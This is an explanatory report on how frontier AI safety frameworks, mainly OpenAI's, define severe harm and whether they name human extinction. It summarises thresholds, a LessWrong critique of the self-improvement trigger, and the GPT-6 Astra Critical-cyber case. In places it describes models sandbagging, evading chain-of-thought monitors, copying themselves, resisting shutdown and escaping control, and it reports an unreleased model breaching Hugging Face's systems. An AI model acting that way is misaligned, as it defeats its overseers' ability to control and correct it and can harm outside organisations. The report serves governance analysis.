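# How frontier AI safety frameworks define severe harm, and whether they name human extinction

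## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and extinction risk

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will identify, measure and reduce the most severe risks of its models. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies usually handle everyday problems, such as mistaken or biased answers, in other policies. The frameworks cover a few extreme dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against human intentions or automate AI research faster than anyone can oversee it.

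Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks began as a voluntary practice but are becoming a legal duty in California and the European Union (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

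The heads of several of these companies have signed a public warning that AI poses a risk of human extinction. A company's framework links the risks it worries about to specific actions, so it is reasonable to check whether the framework mentions extinction.

### How a framework works

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the if-then rule that most frameworks share. If a model acquires a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a bioweapon, then the company must assess it more closely and may have to strengthen its protections before going further. To apply such a rule, a company needs a harm definition, a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, safeguards and a decision.

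A company might want to keep its models from contributing to a biological attack that kills thousands of people. That outcome is the company's harm definition. It sets how bad an event must be for the framework to cover it, and does not yet refer to AI.

A threat model describes how someone could use an AI model to cause harm. For example, company staff and outside biosecurity experts might picture a few people with basic scientific training who want to spread a known pathogen. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that such people lack expertise, which a model could supply by walking them through laboratory protocols. OpenAI has divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Language models help mostly where people lack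 information, and much less where they lack materials or hands-on laboratory skill.

The company then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of help it considers too much. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had settled on slight variations of the same test of whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. "Significantly" has no agreed definition, so developers use their own judgement. Some compare the model with the tools or online resources of a fixed year, such as 2021 or 2023, and others with whatever is publicly available today. A moving baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk to the one before, so no single release looks alarming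 but the total risk grows.

To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the company runs evaluations. Some are written tests of biological knowledge. In red-teaming exercises, biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people perform with and without the model. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, since one result is unlikely to be conclusive. Even a combination leaves gaps: Anterola and colleagues found that most existing tests concentrate on the stages where knowledge is the obstacle, while later stages with the gravest potential consequences lack agreed tests.

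METR asked for two safeguards if the model can give the forbidden help with bioweapons. The company must make it impossible for any user, including employees, to get that help, for example by training the model to refuse and monitoring its use. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can get around those restrictions.

The decision depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Under METR's proposal, a company that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even internally. A company that cannot protect the weights should secure them as well as it can and not develop more models with such abilities until its security improves. A company that can do both may keep deploying the model even after it crosses a capability threshold, which preserves the model's benefits for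 medical research.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

People use the phrase "severe harm threshold" to mean three things. A harm definition specifies the size of an outcome, such as thousands of deaths. A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, such as guide a novice through producing a pathogen. A risk threshold limits how probable a harm of a given size may be.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of risk thresholds that other industries have long used. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI company could in principle write a similar rule,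 for instance that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than some fraction of a percentage point.

A formula that Anterola and colleagues use for misuse risks makes the relation between the three terms easier to see:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempted attacks per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H the expected harm of a success. For a bioweapon, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, because the attackers must complete every stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50% chance at each of five stages. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance to 90% at two stages, the overall chance rises to about 10%, even though the other three stages are as hard as before.

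A harm definition sets a floor for H. A capability threshold marks the point at which the company believes the model would raise P, or perhaps N, too far. Only a risk threshold limits the resulting risk. A harm definition of 1,000 deaths determines which events the framework covers, but someone who mistakes it for a risk threshold might think the company accepts 999 deaths. Companies have contributed to this confusion. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", even though it defined them by what a model could do and gave no likelihood or severity of harm.

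Capability thresholds are the most common kind in the frameworks because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers can test an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Computing power is even easier to measure, and EU law uses it to select models for closer scrutiny, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own, but recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to set capability thresholds. A company that has no risk thresholds may guard against what is possible without considering how likely it is, and may tolerate far more risk in one field than in another.

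That recommendation has proved hard to follow for biology. When Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to bioweapons in 2026, they judged the public evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold and assigned no values to N or H. A company that sets a biological capability threshold today is therefore making an informed guess about the risk above and below it.

### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophic risk

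Human extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover.

"Catastrophic risk" has no agreed definition, and the figures attached to it vary widely. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register as an example of how governments define large-scale risks. The register classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which it describes as "somewhat arbitrary". California's statute refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Some companies give no figure, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the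 lack of quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of current frameworks.

All of these numbers are far smaller than the death toll of human extinction. Ten thousand people are about one in every 800,000 now alive. Extinction would be a catastrophe in this sense, but almost all catastrophes would kill far fewer people, so a company that promises to prevent catastrophes has not necessarily considered extinction.

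A framework can address human extinction in three ways. It can name extinction explicitly. It can describe a pathway that might lead to extinction, such as a loss of control over AI systems or an engineered pandemic, without using the word. Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons, for example, concerns damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Or a framework can define severe harm by a lower figure that extinction would exceed, such as "more than 1,000 deaths".

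Covering extinction without naming it may be good enough where the same ability leads to both the smaller and the larger harm. Safeguards that keep novices from making a known pathogen, for example, also offer some protection against worse attacks. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because refusals and account monitoring defend against human users and do little about a model that pursues aims its developers never intended. A single figure, such as 1,000 deaths, also puts 1,001 deaths and extinction in the same class, which gives the company no reason to demand more certainty as the stakes rise. Safety regulators commonly pair numbers of deaths with permitted frequencies, so they can require larger accidents to be rarer than small ones.

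In its 2023 proposal, METR named human extinction and suggested a different response to it than to bioweapons. METR wrote that if AI could cause human extinction, adequate protection would be extraordinarily hard to achieve and might require major advances in basic science. It suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause in that case. For bioweapons, it described safeguards that would allow deployment to continue.

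### Where the frameworks came from

METR published that proposal in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. METR asked each developer to specify which dangerous AI abilities it could not yet handle, what protections it relied on, which tests would give early warning, what it would do if a model's abilities exceeded those protections, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could accept a halt that depended on test results. It said that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation and did not expect them to contain the risks.

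The proposal also had an escape clause for a developer that believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of stopping it. In some scenarios, that developer might continue to build more capable models. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published its policy in the same month and was the first major AI company to do so. It credits the Alignment Research Center with the idea. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

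Governments then turned the practice into an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

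The pledge was voluntary, and companies could decide for themselves what "severe" and "intolerable" meant. They could base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting, or other factors. The text does not specify a number of deaths or mention extinction. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and in forms that were hard for outsiders to compare or check.

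Some of the same companies' leaders had been much more explicit in May 2023, before any of these frameworks existed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* to make the most severe concerns easier to voice. It calls for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott all signed it. The New York Times counted more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

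The sentence names extinction, but it does not estimate how likely extinction is or commit anyone to a particular measure. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, and within a year their companies had each published a framework for severe risks. It is reasonable to ask whether any of those frameworks uses the word "extinction".

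## OpenAI's definitions of severe harm from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published three documents that define the worst harms its models might cause, and none uses the word "extinction". The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the earliest of the three, comes closest. In a footnote, it defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", and adds that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

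Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out sixteen months later. It replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" and "many individuals" with "thousands of people", and left out existential risk. In May 2026 the company added a separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, with much lower figures.

| Document | Harm to people | Economic harm | Existential risk |
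|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Named |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not named |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | $1 billion in a single incident | Not named |

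OpenAI's change log for version 2 lists twelve key changes but not the removal of existential risk from the framework. Extinction still falls within the 2025 definition, since it would kill far more than thousands of people. But OpenAI deleted its only explicit statement that the framework was meant to deal with existential risk.

That statement had few practical consequences even in 2023. OpenAI sorted risks into four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from low to critical, but did not attach a grade or a safeguard to existential risk as such. The most severe outcomes in its grading tables were millions of deaths from a new pathogen and an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself, gets better at doing so, and gains abilities faster than people can react. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education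 company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the categories left out existential risk, which it called "likely mythical". The article was right that none of the four describes the end of humanity, but it overlooked the footnote, and OpenAI had chosen the categories as "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the death toll in version 2, from 2025, is 40 times the one in the 2026 document. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the economic figure is 200 times as high. Both death tolls are much further from extinction than from each other, since the death of 8 billion people would be four million times version 2's figure.

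The 2026 figure counts only deaths in a single incident. Version 2 also counts grave injuries and has no single-incident limit, so it could cover thousands of deaths spread over many attacks. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would meet the 2026 figure but fall well short of severe harm in version 2.

OpenAI adopted the lower figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's frontier AI law, which uses the same figures. It did not tighten its own standard. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. It warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, because it wants to be free to revise the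 Preparedness Framework as the science and its own practices develop. It defends the high bar in version 2 by saying that it gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that OpenAI's other safety work covers many smaller harms.

### Would an extinction scenario meet OpenAI's five criteria?

Version 2 reserves its strictest procedures for three areas that OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company tests each covered model in these areas and prepares safeguards in advance. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

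Two scenarios help show whether these criteria can include human extinction. In a pandemic scenario, a few people use a model to design a pathogen that kills everyone. In a takeover scenario, AI systems take over a company's AI research, become too capable for people to control, and eventually cause human extinction.

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The pathway need only lead to thousands of deaths, and OpenAI does not ask how probable it is. The pandemic scenario therefore passes easily, while the takeover scenario is more contested. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that standard accounts of existential catastrophe often involve self-improvement, and warns that people who focus on insignificant paths to danger may overlook the most significant ones. His title concerns what an AI system would want, but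 OpenAI's self-improvement category also covers a company using its models to build better ones, which could happen whatever the models want.

Measurability is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI must be able to test for abilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. A company can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work or speeds up AI research, but it can't test for extinction. Other parts of the takeover scenario are harder to test. In 2023, OpenAI's critical level included any model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction, or steal its own weights. In 2025, the company moved autonomous replication to a list of Research Categories, because it considered the threat models too immature for a Tracked Category. The list also includes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could, and undermining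 safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or AI systems that monitor the model.

OpenAI promises to study these Research Categories and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. If a model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category, the company must also report on its safeguards against misalignment, and those safeguards must withstand any tendency to undermine them that the company has found. But a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown would not cross a threshold for that reason alone. In that case, OpenAI plans to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category.

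Nuclear weapons are on the same list, which shows that a large potential death toll is not enough to make a capability a Tracked Category. They could kill thousands of people, but OpenAI points out that no one can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get.

Both extinction scenarios are severe by any standard, though the criterion gives them no more weight than a risk that could kill 3,000 people.

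A risk is "net new" only if people could not cause the same outcome with tools such as those available in 2021 and no frontier AI. OpenAI considers the scale, the attacker and the cost, so an old weapon can qualify if AI makes it available to people who could not have built it before. The pandemic and takeover scenarios both meet this test. A nuclear war might not, even if an AI system's bad advice helped to start it, because governments could fight one with their existing arsenals.

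The last criterion requires a harm that people feel immediately or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A sudden attack that caused extinction would meet it, because extinction cannot be remedied. Slow scenarios are harder to judge. If governments and companies handed one decision after another to AI systems until people could no longer take them back, each step might be reversible when it was taken, and it would be hard to say when the harm had occurred.

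OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a company can drop a diffuse risk from its framework. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion and reserved the critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which it called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it removed the category because persuasion did not fit the new criteria, and argued that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not cope with critical-level persuasion even if it knew about the danger and tried to prepare. He also argued that a company should track risks long before they become problems.

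The criteria work well for extinction scenarios that begin with an AI capability OpenAI can already test and that could also cause a smaller disaster, but less well for gradual or hard-to-measure scenarios, including some of the main ones in which people might lose control of AI.

### What the High and Critical thresholds require

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could significantly increase an existing risk, while one that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

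| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
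| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

A model that reaches High in biology needs strong security controls, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. In cybersecurity, the company must also protect against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, the table in version 2 lists only security controls as a requirement.

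If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published version 2. It said that it had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

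The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that version 2 was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. He still thought it was clearly better than the 2023 version, which had only one sentence on alignment, partly because OpenAI now dealt prominently with misaligned models in use inside the company.

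OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Version 2 drops that condition, so a model that helped the general public make known pathogens would presumably count only as High. For cybersecurity, however, OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold. The 2023 text required a model to find exploits "across all software projects", while version 2 requires it to find them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

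OpenAI comes closest to describing extinction when it explains why these Critical thresholds matter. It writes that if many people could create new pathogens that were both deadly and easily transmitted, the result "could cause millions of deaths", and society would have few defences. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 people now alive, which is far short of extinction.

Version 2 explains the self-improvement threshold without giving a number of deaths. OpenAI writes that a major acceleration in AI research could produce new capabilities and dangers faster than OpenAI's oversight could identify them, including "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself". Version 2 does not discuss what an uncontrolled system might do to people. This passage is still the closest it comes to the 2023 mention of existential risk, because the damage from an AI system that no one can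 stop has no obvious upper limit.

OpenAI gives a related warning under cybersecurity. A model with High cyber capabilities that could also act on its own for long periods might get past the company's monitoring and containment, and so weaken its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

Halting development is a strong response to any of these dangers, but OpenAI would apply the same test before resuming work whether it feared thousands of deaths or the loss of human control.

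### Whether the self-improvement threshold triggers too late

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either of two conditions. The first is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or early sign. The second is a fivefold acceleration in model generations over the 2024 pace, continued "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, which confirms that the acceleration has already happened. The company gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation and suggests that the acceleration would shorten such a step to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

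*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is far too late. If "several months" means six, then at five times the 2024 speed OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress in that time, or between six and seven model generations. Including the progress made on the way to that speed, the post puts the total at roughly three years. This assumes that the acceleration stops at fivefold, but the writer expects it to reach tenfold or more. Even if "several" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

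The critic also dismisses the leading indicator, arguing that by the time a model does AI research better than the best people, the ability OpenAI wanted to be warned about already exists.

OpenAI's earlier text supports part of this criticism. In 2023 OpenAI put a model at the critical level if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously. Its example was a model that found and confirmed a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result, so a single discovery of that kind might have been enough to reach the critical level. Version 2 still describes the threshold as fully automated AI research, but defines it by superhuman ability or months of much faster progress.

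Measurement is another problem. OpenAI does not explain how to judge whether two new models represent equal progress, and it does not define a superhuman research scientist. The critic cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of how quickly the algorithms for a model's initial training improve. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range for one of the better-measured trends in AI. Many recent gains have come from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely. OpenAI might therefore have trouble telling a fivefold acceleration from a smaller one.

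The critic also found that external organisations had tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, for biological capabilities, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but not for self-improvement. OpenAI decided for itself whether the model had reached the threshold, although a halt would have been very costly to the company.

The critic proposed replacing the threshold with one based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Development would stop when an independent body found that the horizon had passed two months, about the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference. The critic expected this to leave roughly two years to prepare. This rule would be more concrete than OpenAI's but hard to apply, because evaluators would need a set of tasks that each take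 a person two months.

The best reply to the charge that OpenAI would act too late is that it has to act before a model reaches Critical. It describes the High threshold as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for Critical. It also requires additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

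OpenAI's conduct in cybersecurity gives this reply some support. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Although its evaluations were still preliminary, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. If OpenAI applied the same rule to self-improvement, it would not have to wait for several months of accelerated progress before acting.

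The reply does not fully answer the criticism. The self-improvement entry for High requires only security controls, and the explicit order to halt applies at Critical. A useful forecast also depends on measuring how fast research is accelerating, which the critic considers almost unmeasurable. Evaluators have no test for a company's rate of research as clear as the cybersecurity test of whether a model has broken into a particular system.

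The question has become more urgent since OpenAI wrote the threshold. The company later published an account of how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described 2026 as the year this way of working took off at OpenAI.

### What happens if a rival releases a comparable model

Version 2 adds a clause, absent in 2023, under which OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share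 information to support the claim that they are.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. The argument is easiest to accept for misuse. If terrorists can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals will prevent fewer attacks, and they may hinder legitimate users, such as biologists, for a smaller gain in safety.

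The argument is weaker for loss of control. A rival's poorly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's model safer, and a second such model would add another opportunity for disaster. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in that situation, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, which is why the LessWrong critic calls the clause an "escape hatch". OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the rival, but even modest safeguards would meet that standard if the rival had none.

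METR's 2023 proposal had a similar exception, but a developer that used it would have had to tell the authorities that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, but could still say that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

### Loss of control and residual risk in the 2026 document

The Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With the last two, OpenAI brought back subjects it had removed from its Tracked Categories a year earlier. Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, and loss of control includes much of what the company had moved to its Research Categories.

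OpenAI divides model capabilities into three tiers. In biology, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat version 2's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The cybersecurity tiers follow the same pattern. OpenAI lowered the number of deaths in its harm definition from thousands to just over 50 but kept the capability thresholds almost unchanged. It evidently did not derive those thresholds from the death toll, since a much smaller attack would presumably require less help from a model.

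The loss-of-control tiers are new. OpenAI defines loss of control as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes cases where a model evades its developer's or user's controls, or autonomously does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

At Tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks with several steps but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. At Tier 2, it performs about as well as an expert on long projects and can reliably escape detection in many kinds of test. It can also evade people who monitor its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and works independently for long periods, and monitoring can no longer reliably reveal whether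 it is evading human control. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it.

That example resembles the middle of many extinction scenarios, but OpenAI does not extend it to extinction. It calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. The figure of 50 deaths in a single incident fits poorly with a gradual loss of control, which might not involve an identifiable incident until very late. OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by listing loss of control as a separate risk.

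Before OpenAI deploys a model under this framework, it evaluates which tier the model has reached, examines the safeguards, and considers how large and how likely the remaining harm is. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may continue development and release the model, but it must document why it accepted the risk and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that judgement.

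This procedure resembles a risk threshold because OpenAI considers both the size and the probability of harm. But the company does not say what probability of 50 deaths, or of extinction, it would accept. Unlike version 2, the document does not require an automatic halt at the highest tier and has no clause about rivals.

OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, makes recommendations but cannot block a decision. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks.

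OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before a model reached the Critical level, but it did not manage to. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI did not indicate in its August announcement whether the next version would keep the 2025 definition of severe harm or restore the reference to existential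 risk.

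## GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, so the company was applying the strictest part of its Preparedness Framework for the first time. It published much of the timeline in August and the rest in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the release.

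| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run and many other workloads on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
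| 3 September | Released Astra with its advanced cyber abilities restricted |

The pauses had different causes. The two-week pause came after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This pause affected some of Astra's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks.

OpenAI imposed the restrictions of 7 August in response to Astra's own abilities. Training and tests that met the new security requirements could continue, but a "significant number" of workloads had to wait, and OpenAI prioritized safety research. The larger runs that it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

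### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

A model can reach Critical in two ways, one of which is being able to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tested Astra for this ability with automated benchmarks and expert-led trials, and the security company Irregular ran its own tests. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High.

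| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software similar to some of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
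| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many steps, at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component. OpenAI suspected that this score was too high, because the model could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

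None of these scores alone could establish whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. For its biological tests, OpenAI publishes "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. It gave none for the cybersecurity benchmarks in the Astra system card, so readers can see that Astra improved but cannot tell what score would have suggested it was Critical.

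The expert-led trials matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's security specialists asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well protected. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to try the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

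Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found severe flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The difference may be partly due to the test conditions. In OpenAI's trials, Astra had web access and could divide its work among up to 64 subagents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access.

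Two products are also rather few for a threshold that refers to "many" systems, a word OpenAI has not defined. But OpenAI allows its Safety Advisory Group to rely on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the group had good reason to err on the side of caution. OpenAI would lose time and money if it wrongly rated Astra as Critical, but it might release a dangerous model with weaker protections if it wrongly rated Astra as High.

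### Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development

Version 2 requires a complete halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused parts of it, but did not announce a complete halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but this is a weaker response than the halt in version 2.

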